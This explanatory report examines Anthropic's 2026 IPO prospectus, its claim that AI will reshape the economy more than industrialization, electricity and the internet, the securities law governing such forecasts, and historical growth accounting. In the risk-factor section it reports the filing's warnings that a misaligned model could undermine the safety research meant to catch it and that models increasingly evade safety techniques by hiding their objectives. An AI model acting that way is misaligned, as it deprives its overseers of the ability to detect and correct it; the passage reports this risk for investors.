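# Anthropic's 2026 prospectus and its claim that AI will change the economy more than industrialization, electricity and the internet

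## The prospectus and the claim to be judged

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops the Claude family of AI models. Former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded it in 2021 after disagreements there over direction and governance (Beatrice Nolan, *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth*, 2026). Axios attributes its strong position in the AI race largely to an early focus on business customers (*Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, which required it to publish a prospectus, a long document about its business, finances and risks. About seven weeks before the sale, Reuters, citing a draft of the prospectus, reported that Anthropic was betting on AI to transform the world economy "more profoundly than industrialization, electricity and the internet".

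### What a prospectus is

A company writes a prospectus to describe itself and its risks to people who may buy its shares. An American company preparing an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the general public, includes the prospectus in a registration statement called Form S-1. It files the form with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets.

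SEC staff review a registration statement and can ask for changes, but the agency does not vouch for its contents. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the usual notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus and that telling a buyer otherwise is a criminal offense. A forecast is therefore no more credible for appearing in an SEC filing. Past revenue figures have more backing, because auditors check the annual accounts and buyers can sue over a material misstatement. A prediction about the world economy is a statement of belief, and a disappointed buyer would have a hard time proving that the company never held it.

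The prospectus is older than the SEC. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (2026), Bhaskar Chakravorti traces it back to the railway manias, when promoters sold the public shares in lines that often did not exist yet. The word count in his title gives an idea of how much of a modern prospectus is warnings. Zvi Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus closely for *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) and found much of it to be repetitive boilerplate, with a few parts that matter a great deal.

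Professional investors and analysts are the main audience for Anthropic's prospectus, and some of them had decided what they wanted from it long before they could read it. In June the research firm PitchBook (2026) published a scorecard on the company with several provisional marks. PitchBook would lower one of them if the S-1 contained no credible plan for buying computing power from several suppliers after 2029. It gave Anthropic's governance 8.0 but allowed that the filing could move that mark anywhere from 5.5 to 8.5. City AM, in *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*, described the IPO process as the public's first detailed look at how fast Anthropic was growing and what it was spending on computing.

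Anthropic's prospectus discusses the future of the economy mostly because the company's past revenue cannot justify its price. Its revenue in 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, and by May 2026 its estimated valuation was $965 billion, about 210 times as much. Echo Wang of Reuters reported in August, in *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say*, that Wall Street was valuing the company on revenue two years away, further ahead than usual. The story attributed this to the difficulty of valuing a company whose spending on computing, model training and hiring still weighs on its margins. Investors were betting that revenue would grow faster than those costs. A company's account of its future market gives investors a reason to expect such growth, but the company has a strong interest in making that market look large.

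Unlike most companies, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must legally weigh stockholders' financial interests against the interests of other people its conduct affects and against a stated public purpose. Anthropic gives that purpose on the prospectus cover as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". With that purpose in its charter, Anthropic would probably write about AI's effect on the world even if no share price depended on it.

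### From confidential draft to first trading

On June 1, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft Form S-1 (Anthropic, 2026). Confidential submission lets SEC staff begin reviewing the document before competitors and the press can see it. Anthropic had not set a price or a number of shares, and it said the draft gave it the option to go public once the SEC finished its review.

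The contents stayed private until September 28, when Reuters reported on a copy it had seen. Anthropic published the Form S-1 on October 26. The form left the number of shares and the price blank and included a notice that the information "is not complete and may be changed".

An amendment of November 2 changed the prospectus by adding third-quarter results. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), reported quarterly revenue of $17 billion, nearly four times Anthropic's revenue for all of 2025. Nolan, in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), stressed that growth had slowed and that the company was again making an operating loss. Anthropic set a price range on November 10. Law360's *AI Giant Anthropic Launches Plans For Estimated $61B IPO* put the planned raise at about $61 billion.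 The shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19 under the symbol ANT.

The Reuters story describes a draft whose annual results stop at the end of 2025. Those results are old for a company whose revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times its revenue in the same months of 2025. Where the draft and the public filing differ, the public filing is the better guide to what Anthropic told the people who bought its shares.

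### Where the claim comes from

The story by Wang (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs*, opens with the comparison to industrialization, electricity and the internet. The Korea Times printed it a few hours later under the same title, crediting only Reuters (2026). Both copies paraphrase the comparison and attribute it with the words "according to its IPO prospectus seen by Reuters". The story contains no direct quotations from the prospectus. It is hard to tell who at Reuters wrote the paraphrase, because the fuller copy credits Wang and a colleague with the reporting and a third journalist, Sayantani Ghosh, with the writing.

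Reuters did quote the draft when the exact wording seemed important. Its follow-up story the next day, which the Utah news site KSL carried as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, quotes several passages, including one in which Anthropic expects demand for advanced AI to be "limited principally by the availability of compute". Compute means the chips, data centers and cloud services that companies use to train and run AI models.

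The Reuters paraphrase may be accurate, but it compresses the claim into an opening sentence, so it is weak evidence of exactly what Anthropic claimed. "Massive bet" is a journalist's phrase, and as far as the story shows, so is "more profoundly", which comes with no date or unit of measurement. A technology might raise output by more than electricity did without spreading faster or changing daily life more deeply. The founders' letter in the public filing, quoted in TechSpot's *Anthropic files to go public* (2026), calls AI "one of the most consequential technologies in human history". That is a milder claim, because it doesn't rank AI above the other great technologies.

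The rest of Wang's story is mostly about Anthropic's finances. The company's revenue grew 12-fold in 2025, to nearly $4.6 billion. The same year it lost more than $8 billion on its operations and $42 billion in all, with an accounting charge making up most of the difference. The share sale could value the company at more than $2 trillion, and it planned to spend $518 billion on "cloud, computing and infrastructure obligations".

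The copies differ on how soon Anthropic planned to spend that last sum. The Korea Times has "in coming year", which becomes "next year" in the summary box above the story. The copy with Wang's byline, on the website of an American radio station, also has "in coming year". But the technology writer John Gruber, in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy* (2026), linked to the story on Reuters' own site and quoted the same sentence with "in coming years". Most likely an "s" was lost, since "in coming years" is normal English and "in coming year" is not. Newspapers that take an agency's first version do not always pick up its corrections.

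Whatever the grammar, the $518 billion cannot be spending for a single year. Anthropic's total operating expenses in 2025 were $12.65 billion, so it would have had to multiply them by about 41 in twelve months, starting with some $20 billion in cash and short-term investments. According to the follow-up story, Anthropic expects to spend at least $518 billion "over a decade" with six partners, with payments to Google running until July 2033 and payments to Amazon until April 2036. Leo Almazora's *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (2026) also spreads the sum over the next decade. The average is about $52 billion a year, which is still a huge amount for a company of this size but a tenth of what a reader of The Korea Times would have understood.

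The Information had reported a nearly identical total in early September, in *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. The eleven months are the time Anthropic took to sign the deals, but readers could also mistake them for the payment period, which is longer.

These sums are spending commitments, which are future payments a company has contracted to make. Anthropic's are mostly for compute and infrastructure over several years. Management can cut a budget in a bad year, but Anthropic wrote in the draft that about 80% of the $518 billion was either non-cancelable or payable whether or not it used the capacity. By the November amendment, the total had reached $895.4 billion. The Associated Press reported that $70 billion of that, less than 8%, would fall due within twelve months.

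### Four questions

The Reuters sentence runs straight from a view of economic history to a bet by one company. Anyone who wants to judge the bet has to take the steps in between one at a time:

1. Is it plausible that AI will change the economy more than industrialization, electricity and the internet did?
2. How much of the resulting gain will become revenue for AI companies?
3. Will that revenue cover the spending commitments?
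4. What does the share price assume about all of this?

Whether AI changes the economy more than earlier technologies did is a separate question from whether investment in it pays off. British investors in the 1840s were right that railways would remake the economy, but many of them lost heavily on railway shares. AI could also fall well short of electricity's effect and still earn Anthropic enough to pay its suppliers, because even $895.4 billion spread over many years is small beside the world economy.

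Readers probably overlook the step from economic gain to revenue more often than any other. If a new tool saves a firm a million dollars and costs it fifty thousand, the firm keeps most of the gain, and competition between AI companies pushes the price down further. How much any one AI company keeps then depends on how many survive. Gruber thinks Anthropic's offering makes sense only if Anthropic wins the race outright, but in June Axios called a winner-take-all market unlikely. Reported revenue also depends on accounting methods. City AM noted that Anthropic appears to book some sales through cloud platforms gross, counting the customer's full payment, including the platform's share. OpenAI reports certain cloud sales net of that share, so the same customer spending can look larger in Anthropic's accounts than in OpenAI's.

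The timing of Anthropic's commitments matters as much as their size. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion over a year, slightly less than the $70 billion of commitments falling due, and it also has to pay salaries and other costs. It can close the gap by growing or by drawing on the money it has raised, but it signed the long contracts on the assumption that it would grow. In *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (2026), the analyst Azeem Azhar was convinced by the public filing that Anthropic had become a real business with satisfied customers. He did not find an answer there to whether it could keep growing fast enough to pay for the compute it had promised to buy.

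A company that pays every bill on time can still be a poor investment if its share price is too high. Wang reported that in August Anthropic was projecting revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, compared with $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. An investor who pays a price based on the 2028 projection has already paid for most of that growth, and may earn no more than an ordinary return even if Anthropic meets its forecast.

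## What the filing says AI will do, and how it qualifies that

Anthropic's seven founders put much of their case for AI into a letter that accompanies the public filing. Turner (2026), in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*, reproduces its central passage. The founders place AI among the most consequential technologies in history, then write that, "If managed well", it could speed up science, "greatly increase economic growth rates", make major diseases curable and solve problems that have defeated earlier generations. Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom*, picks out the phrase "age of miracles" and hopes that range from perhaps curing cancer to shortening the lines at the DMV, the state offices that issue driving licenses.

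Anthropic makes its boldest claims about medicine. In another passage that Turner quotes, the company says it believes AI "will profoundly accelerate the rate of progress in biology and medicine". It is less certain about the results, saying only that this will "potentially" cure cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease, rare genetic diseases and the major infections. As evidence that the acceleration has begun, Anthropic reports using Claude to discover a molecular machine that "might have the potential" to become a biotechnology tool, perhaps for editing genes. If the discovery holds up, it is a real result, but it is still very far from a cure for Alzheimer's.

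The Harvard historian Jill Lepore reports the filing's most direct statement about the economy in *Anthropic上市与天堂的货币化* (2026; roughly, "Anthropic's listing and the monetization of paradise"), an article the Chinese site ifeng published in translation. According to Lepore, Anthropic believes that the spread of AI through the world economy is among the greatest opportunities in history to improve how people live and work, and that this spread has only just begun. The claim is hard to test because, if the spread has only just begun, Anthropic would expect small economic effects today, as would a skeptic. The founders promise faster growth but don't give a date or a growth rate that would distinguish the two views.

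### The comparison with earlier technologies

The closest match to the Reuters comparison in these passages is a warning. In a line that Turner quotes, Anthropic writes that along with AI's economic value there may be disruption of the kind that earlier technologies caused, "but greater in magnitude". Like the sentence in the Reuters story, this line ranks AI above earlier technologies, but it compares only the disruption, is qualified by "may", and names no earlier technology. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO statement*, quotes a firmer line from page 186 of the filing, where Anthropic writes, without making a comparison, that AI's rapid advance "will impact the economy and society" in ways that could be very disruptive.

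It is unclear whether the draft's comparison with industrialization, electricity and the internet remained in the public filing. Turner, Garfinkle, Lepore and Carpenter all quote the public filing on the promise or danger of AI, but none quotes a sentence that names all three developments. Lepore's omission is the strongest sign that Anthropic dropped the line, because her article is about an 1833 promise of paradise through machinery, and a sentence ranking AI above industrialization would have suited it. But the filing is more than 300 pages long and each writer chose only a handful of passages, so even together these omissions are weak evidence.

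Anthropic may have kept the comparison in a part of the filing that attracted little attention. It may also have softened the comparison during the SEC's review, since SEC staff often ask companies to support a sweeping claim or restate it as a belief. Or the draft may have said something less specific, which Reuters reported as a ranking. Reading the drafts can settle which explanation is right. Under SEC staff policy, a company that uses confidential review has to make its earlier drafts public at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares, and Anthropic published its filing exactly 15 days before it set a price range.

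Nolan reported in September that the draft referred to "existential risks to humanity", and the public filing has nearly the same words. The extinction warning is therefore better documented as Anthropic's own language than the headline-making comparison with industrialization, electricity and the internet.

### From powerful AI to the wider economy

The vision rests on a chain of cause and effect that starts with what Anthropic calls powerful AI. Lepore notes that the company avoids the more familiar and more disputed terms "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence". In the filing, Anthropic defines powerful AI as AI that matches or exceeds top human experts in most professional and scientific fields and can act on the physical world through robots and other devices. Both abilities matter for the economic claim, because a system that could only think would still have to wait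 for people to run its experiments and build its designs.

Anthropic's main route to powerful AI is Claude. According to Lepore's account of the filing, each new version contributes directly to building the next. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its models already "write a large and growing share of our code", and reports that they increasingly do its research. Better models help researchers build the next model sooner, with less human work in each round. Anthropic calls the end point "closing the loop", meaning that AI improves AI without waiting for people. Mowshowitz considers this the core of the business plan and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to get there.

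The loop is plausible, but how much it speeds things up depends on the work that AI does not yet do. If writing code is half the labor of building a new model and AI makes it instantaneous, the other half still takes as long as before, so the whole project goes only twice as fast. To speed it up further, AI also has to choose the experiments and judge the results. Even then, a training run that needs a hundred thousand chips for three months would still need them if AI designed it. Progress also tends to get harder as the easy ideas run out. If each model makes research 20% faster but the next improvement takes 20% more work, the pace stays the same.

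Anthropic has a commercial reason to push the loop as far as it can. *Anthropic files S-1 paperwork for blockbuster AI IPO* (Dotson, 2026) quotes the company telling investors that its success depends largely on continuing to develop "the most advanced and capable AI models". If a rival's loop runs faster, Anthropic's models fall behind, and customers who want the best model go elsewhere. Anthropic therefore needs the process that is supposed to transform the economy in order to stay in business.

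The last link is AI's spread from software into other industries. Software came first because programs are text, which language models produce, and a computer can check much of a program by running it. Health care and the life sciences, which Anthropic names among its growing markets, have no such quick test, because the pace of an experiment on living cells depends on the cells. Anthropic's answer is to give Claude control of the laboratory. Lepore describes a standard in the filing that lets AI agents operate microscopes, machines that dispense liquids, and ordinary robotic arms. Beyond the laboratory, the filing points to robotics and the physical world in general.

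That last link has the least evidence. Coding tools are Anthropic's main source of revenue, which shows that the first market exists. A robotic arm in a laboratory repeats a small set of motions on standard equipment, but hospitals, building sites and farms are much less orderly, and regulators, unions and existing machinery all slow adoption there. The comparison with electricity depends mostly on those places, because electricity changed the economy by spreading to nearly all of them.

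### Amodei's two essays

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a co-founder, published most of this reasoning long before the filing, in an October 2024 essay called *Machines of Loving Grace*. He was already avoiding the term "artificial general intelligence", which he thought carried too much science fiction and hype, and preferred "powerful AI". He meant a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and can control laboratory equipment and robots through a computer. Its owner could run millions of copies at once, each working ten to a hundred times faster than a person, which Amodei summarized as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

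The filing's definition is close to the essay's. But the essay compared AI mainly with great scientists, while the filing also compares it with top experts in "professional" fields, which include law, finance, consulting and the other work that large companies pay for.

Much of *Machines of Loving Grace* explains why Amodei did not think a country of geniuses could do everything at once: experiments take time, data can be missing, some systems are too chaotic to predict, laws and habits get in the way, and physics sets limits. He expected AI to work around some of these limits, though not quickly. In biology, he estimated that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years. That is about a tenfold speed-up, far less than the number and speed of the AI copies alone would suggest.

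The 2024 essay was much more tentative about economic growth. Amodei described 20% annual growth in the developing world as a "dream scenario", with half coming from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He said he was hopeful, but not confident, that AI could bring this about. Poor countries can grow faster than rich ones by adopting methods that already exist elsewhere, and several East Asian economies grew around 10% a year for long stretches, but no country has sustained 20%.

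His second essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, came out in January 2026 and is mainly about the dangers. In it, Amodei describes the first essay as suggesting that sustained growth of 10% to 20% a year may be possible. He no longer limits this to developing countries, which makes it a much larger claim. The world economy has lately grown by about 3% a year, a rate that doubles it in 23 years. At 10% it would double in a little over seven years, and at 20% in less than four. Any rate in that range, sustained for a decade across the whole economy, would put AI's effect on growth far above anything recorded for electricity or the internet, so this claim goes well beyond the comparison Reuters found in the draft.

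In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei also explains why he thinks AI differs in kind from earlier technologies. Those technologies replaced a narrow range of human abilities, and people moved to work that needed the others. Most Americans once worked in farming, and when machines took over that work, farm workers moved into factories and later into offices. He argues that AI is taking over general cognitive ability, so it may also be able to do the new jobs that people would otherwise move into, and that it is improving faster than workers can retrain. He predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

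If Amodei is right about the breadth of AI's abilities, the comparison with industrialization makes sense, because industrialization also changed what most people did all day. But companies may not use AI as widely or as quickly as its abilities allow. Amodei concedes that some businesses will take years to adopt it, which is why his time range for job losses extends to five years.

In 2024 Dario Amodei wrote that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In January 2026 he thought that powerful AI, and AI that builds its successor by itself, could each be one or two years away. In October 2026 Anthropic still presented powerful AI as a goal. This doesn't refute him, since he gave the early date as a possibility, but investors should treat his other dates as possibilities too.

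*Machines of Loving Grace* also explained why Anthropic had said so little about the benefits of AI. One reason Amodei gave was that a company listing the benefits of its own product sounds like a propagandist. Two years later, Anthropic included a version of that list in its prospectus, a legal document for potential investors.

### How Anthropic qualifies the vision

About 94 pages of the public filing cover risk factors, or what could go wrong for the company. Many apply to almost any young technology company. The relevant ones concern different parts of the argument, and some do not weaken the claim about how much AI will change the economy.

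*Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects its revenue growth to slow, possibly significantly, as its revenue gets larger and its market matures. Growth had already slowed by then. Revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, to $11.6 billion, and then rose by a little under half in the third. At that quarterly rate, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year, so the warning is not alarming in itself. But it seems slightly at odds with the belief that the spread of AI has only begun. A market that is just opening up should not mature for a long time, unless Anthropic means the market for coding tools, where most of its early growth came from.

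The warning about customers concerns Anthropic's revenue rather than AI's effect on the economy. Wang reported from the draft that two customers brought in nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and that many of its largest clients have no long-term contract and could cut their spending or stop. A company that leaves Anthropic will probably keep using AI from another supplier, just as a factory that changed its power supplier in 1920 kept using electricity. AI could therefore change the economy as much as Anthropic predicts even if Anthropic lost customers it had counted on. Anthropic's suppliers have more security than Anthropic does, because it cannot cancel most of its commitments to them.

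Garfinkle found that the filing uses the phrase "limited experience" in several places, on subjects that include management, commercialization, running infrastructure and the sales force. Anthropic had revenue of $41 million in 2023, so it has had very little time to learn how to sell to large companies. It spent more than $3 billion on marketing in the first half of 2026, nearly a fifth of its revenue for the period. The founders write about AI spreading through the economy, but a good part of that depends on persuading one company after another to buy it, which is expensive.

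Anthropic also warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledges that people inside the company share the concern. Euronews' *Anthropic's S-1 IPO filing shows off soaring revenues and high costs* (2026) reports that the danger arises if people fail to develop, deploy and operate AI with "appropriate safeguards, oversight, and security measures". The founders attach a similar condition to the benefits, saying that AI brings cures and growth "if managed well". Anthropic does not predict which outcome will happen, but Reuters' phrase "will transform" turns its conditional claim into a forecast.

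Anthropic puts no probability on the catastrophe in these passages. Amodei has estimated the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, as Nolan reports in the same article. A share price cannot account for human extinction, but many lesser disasters would leave survivors who could sue. For those, Anthropic warns that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic incident.

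The more revealing warnings concern the loop. On page 28, in a passage Carpenter quotes, Anthropic writes that a flaw or bias in today's models could pass into the next ones, "compounding across successive versions of Claude models" in ways that are hard to detect. It also says it may not notice a sharp acceleration in its own progress until after it has happened. Claude now does some of the safety research, and in a passage Nolan cites, Anthropic warns that a misaligned model, one whose behavior departs from what its makers intend, could undermine the research meant to catch it. Models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives. The company says its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline as a result".

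These warnings matter more than the rest because the faster progress and the risk of inherited flaws both come from using Claude to build new versions of Claude. Anthropic can't have that progress without the risk. Slowing down to check each generation would delay the transformation and might let rivals overtake the company, but if it doesn't slow down, its checks may not keep up. The risk section is specific on this point, though critics have complained about its tone and what it leaves out.

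### What US law allows

A company that sells shares based on a vision of the future takes some legal risk, though less than a layman might think. The main rule, Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, lets people who bought shares under a registration statement sue if the document, when it took effect, misstated a material fact or omitted a fact that readers needed in order not to be misled. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The buyers do not have to prove that the company lied or was careless. Directors and underwriting banks can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly, but the company cannot.

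Under this rule, Anthropic could owe damages to its new shareholders if it had overstated its revenue by a billion dollars, even through an honest mistake. The rule matters much less for the comparison with industrialization, electricity and the internet. Section 11 covers the registration statement as it took effect in November, so nobody can sue under it over a sentence that appeared only in the September draft. If the sentence did survive, it is a prediction about the world economy, which was neither true nor false when the statement took effect. Buyers also have at most three years from the offering to sue under Section 11, whereas historians needed decades to measure the effects of electricity.

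The Supreme Court dealt with beliefs of this kind in *Omnicare* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had stated in a registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug makers were legal. The government later accused it of taking kickbacks. Shareholders argued that the statement was false, but the Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. A company can still be liable if it did not hold the opinion, if the opinion contains a false fact, or if the company misled investors by leaving out something about the basis for the opinion. The Court's example of such an omission was a company that says it believes it is obeying the law without having asked a lawyer.

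Amodei published much the same view two years before the filing, so a shareholder could hardly attack the comparison under *Omnicare* as insincere. A claim based on omission is more promising in principle. If Anthropic had withheld its own research showing that customers gained almost nothing from Claude, its stated belief in economic transformation could mislead. No such research has come to light. A claim based on a false fact would have to target the details around the comparison. The statement "Our models write a large and growing share of our code" can be checked against the company's records. Parts of the filing's $30 trillion market estimate can also be checked, even if the estimate as a whole is an opinion.

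The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a safe harbor for forecasts. A company whose shares already trade can avoid liability for a forward-looking statement if it labels the statement as such and adds meaningful warnings, or if the plaintiff fails to prove that the company knew the statement was false. The safe harbor doesn't cover initial public offerings. Investors in a new issue have no record of past forecasts to judge the company by, which is a sensible reason to hold it to a stricter standard.

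The exclusion from the safe harbor largely explains why the prospectus describes a vision where it might have given numbers. American companies rarely put revenue projections in an IPO prospectus. Anthropic's revenue projection for 2028 became public through unnamed sources who spoke to Reuters. Losing the safe harbor matters much less for the comparison with industrialization, electricity and the internet, because that statement contains no figure the company could fail to meet. An older SEC rule still protects forecasts in an IPO filing if the company made them in good faith and with a reasonable basis.

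Courts have also developed their own protection, the "bespeaks caution" doctrine. Its best-known case concerned bonds for the Trump Taj Mahal, a casino in Atlantic City. The prospectus expressed the belief that the casino would earn enough to pay its debts, but it soon failed to do so. In 1993 a federal appeals court threw out the bondholders' suit because the same prospectus had warned them in detail about that risk, including the casino's lack of any operating history. General warnings would not have been enough. Anthropic's warnings about slower growth and departing customers are fairly specific, so they would help it against a claim that it had oversold its business. A warning that AI may matter less than the company thinks would do much more to qualify its belief in faster economic growth than a warning about human extinction would.

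Courts dismiss claims based on the vaguest optimism without considering the warnings that accompany it. They call such optimism puffery, the legal term for sales talk, and hold that it is immaterial because no reasonable investor would rely on it. In *Cutera* (2010), a case against a maker of cosmetic lasers, the federal appeals court that covers California held that the company's description of its employee relations as good was puffery. Such a statement sets no measurable standard, so nobody can show that it was false, and courts assume that investors know how companies talk about themselves. But a company that calls its inventory "in good shape" while knowing that much of it is unsalable can still be liable.

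The claim that AI will change the economy "more profoundly than industrialization, electricity and the internet" is almost a textbook case of puffery. It has no unit or date, and it describes the whole economy rather than anything Anthropic sells. If the company had written that AI would bring 10% growth by 2030, a plaintiff would at least have had something to measure. The law therefore gives a company a reason to make its largest claims in its vaguest language. The law on puffery assumes that investors ignore such language, which is harder to believe when a company at this price is asking them to look many years ahead.

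Leaving a material risk out of a filing can make a company liable, while adding another warning has almost no downside, so the length of a risk section is a poor guide to how worried the company is. But a company can get into legal trouble for describing a danger as hypothetical after it has happened. In 2021, a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Google's parent, Alphabet, on that ground, because the company had told investors that its risks had not materially changed when it had already discovered a privacy flaw. Anthropic's warning about slower growth could have raised a similar question, because the company already had its third-quarter revenue when it published the filing but left the figure out. It added the figure a week later, more than two weeks before the first public buyer paid for a share.

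## How to compare AI with industrialization, electricity and the internet

Checking whether AI will change the economy "more profoundly" than earlier technologies requires a way to measure that change. The economic-history literature offers three measures: the percentage points a technology adds to yearly growth, the years between its invention and its wide effect, and the share of the economy that has to reorganize to use it. These leave out a good deal. Electric light, for example, improved life by more than people's spending on it would suggest, and a cure for Alzheimer's disease would do the same. But the Reuters sentence is about the economy, and these are the best available measures of economic change.

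### Growth accounting

An economy can produce more because it has more machines and buildings, because more people are working, or because the same machines and people have become more productive. Economists divide growth among these causes with a method called growth accounting. Its formula is

ΔY/Y = s_K × ΔK/K + s_L × ΔL/L + ΔA/A

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labor and Δ means the change over a year. The weights s_K and s_L are the shares of national income that go to the owners of capital and to workers. The last term, ΔA/A, is growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more capital and more labor do not explain.

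Suppose that capital grows by 3% in a year, labor by 1% and output by 2.5%. With the weights for Britain in Nicholas Crafts's *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003), 0.4 for capital and 0.6 for labor, capital accounts for 1.2 percentage points of the growth and labor for 0.6. That leaves 0.7 points for total factor productivity. Because this number is calculated as a remainder and not observed directly, it includes better technology and better management along with any errors in the other figures.

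Crafts estimates how much one technology contributes to growth by adding two parts. The first is the growth in the amount of the technology per worker, multiplied by the technology's share of national income. Between 1850 and 1870, steam horsepower per British worker grew by 5.2% a year, but steam engines accounted for only about 1.2% of national income, so this part came to 0.06 percentage points of growth a year. The second is the saving from steam power getting cheaper, which added another 0.06 percentage points. A technology can therefore spread very fast but add little to national growth while it is a small part of the economy.

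Crafts cautions that the result does not show how much slower Britain would have grown without steam, because investors would have put their money into something else. The result also leaves out spillovers, which are gains that nobody pays the technology's suppliers for, such as a better factory layout.

### Steam was a small part of industrialization

James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but steam did not match water as a source of power in Britain until 1830. Early engines worked at low pressure and burned a lot of coal, so a mill on a good river had little reason to switch. Better boilers made high-pressure engines worthwhile in textile mills only in the 1840s.

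Crafts estimates that before 1830 steam added no more than 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of British output per worker. Its contribution peaked at 0.38 points a year between 1850 and 1870, about 80 years after Watt's patent, and roughly two-thirds of that came from railways. Even in 1870, almost half of Britain's steam power was in mining and cotton textiles, while farming and most services used very little.

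Steam alone would be a low bar for AI to clear. Crafts's accounts for the whole British economy imply that industrialization was a much larger change. Output per worker hardly grew between 1760 and 1780, then grew by about 0.4% a year over the next half-century and by nearly 1.2% a year between 1831 and 1873. Steam at its peak explains about a third of the 1.2%. Much of the rest came from other inventions and from new ways of organizing work. For example, inventors originally developed the main advances in textile machinery for other sources of power.

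Growth of 1.2% a year is slow by modern standards, but it was sustained, and that was new. Over the long run before industrialization, average income in most of the world probably grew by 0.1% a year or less, and at 0.1% it takes about 700 years to double. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) shows in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that average income in the United States has grown by about 2.0% a year since roughly 1880, which means it has doubled about every 35 years.

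Economists call this a change of growth regime. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, argues that the essence of the Industrial Revolution was the "invention of a new method of invention" rather than rapid growth at the time. People kept getting better at turning scientific knowledge into useful products. The early benefits were easy to miss because the population was growing quickly. According to *Productivity growth in the Industrial Revolution*, technological change accounted for all of the speed-up in labor productivity growth that let Britain support the extra people without a fall in living standards.

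### Electricity and the factory floor

Electricity was a general-purpose technology that did not change the growth regime. General-purpose technologies start with much room for improvement, come into wide use for many purposes, and make other inventions more useful. Steam and computing are also examples. People have proposed so many others that David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, wonder whether history has been long enough to contain them all.

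Thomas Edison built generating stations in New York and London in 1881. But according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, by 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive power in American factories. Paul David made this delay famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which he wrote to explain why computers were not yet raising productivity.

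The delay had a lot to do with how factories were built. In a steam-powered factory, an engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the move from this system to a separate electric motor for each machine, which took from about 1880 to 1930. Many owners began by using a motor to turn the old shafts for a group of machines, which saved some energy but left the factory much as it was.

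The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. The walls no longer had to support heavy shafting, so a factory could be a light, single-story building with the machines arranged in the order of the work. Materials moved through it faster, and a change in one department didn't stop the whole plant. But an owner whose steam-era factory still worked would usually have lost money by replacing it. Most waited until power from regional utilities became cheap and factory construction boomed in the 1920s.

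Between 1919 and 1929, electricity's share of the power used in American manufacturing rose from just over 50% to nearly 80%. Total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year over that decade, after growing by less than 1% a year for about three decades. David and Wright find that productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries, which suggests a common cause.

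They also credit changes in the labor market. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher relative to other prices than a decade earlier, which gave employers a new reason to hire carefully and keep experienced people. The productivity boom was also much weaker outside manufacturing. Over the decade, total factor productivity rose by 76% in factories but by only 14% on farms, and by 22% in the private economy as a whole, or about 2% a year. Even if electricity caused all of that growth, its contribution would be far below the rates in the more optimistic forecasts for AI.

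### Computing and the internet

The economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, thinks the complaint was premature, because the gains from computing came faster than those from steam. Estimates by Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, which Crafts reproduces, support him. They show that computers, software and telecommunications equipment added 0.68 points a year to US labor productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, when economists were puzzling over the missing gains. That is nearly twice steam's highest figure. A little under 0.2 points of it reflects how American statisticians adjust for improving quality, but computing is still ahead without that adjustment.

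In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Crafts (2001) compared steam, electricity and computing, and judged that computing's contribution was already relatively large before 1995. In his 2003 paper, he suggested that the real paradox may be how much people had expected of computing.

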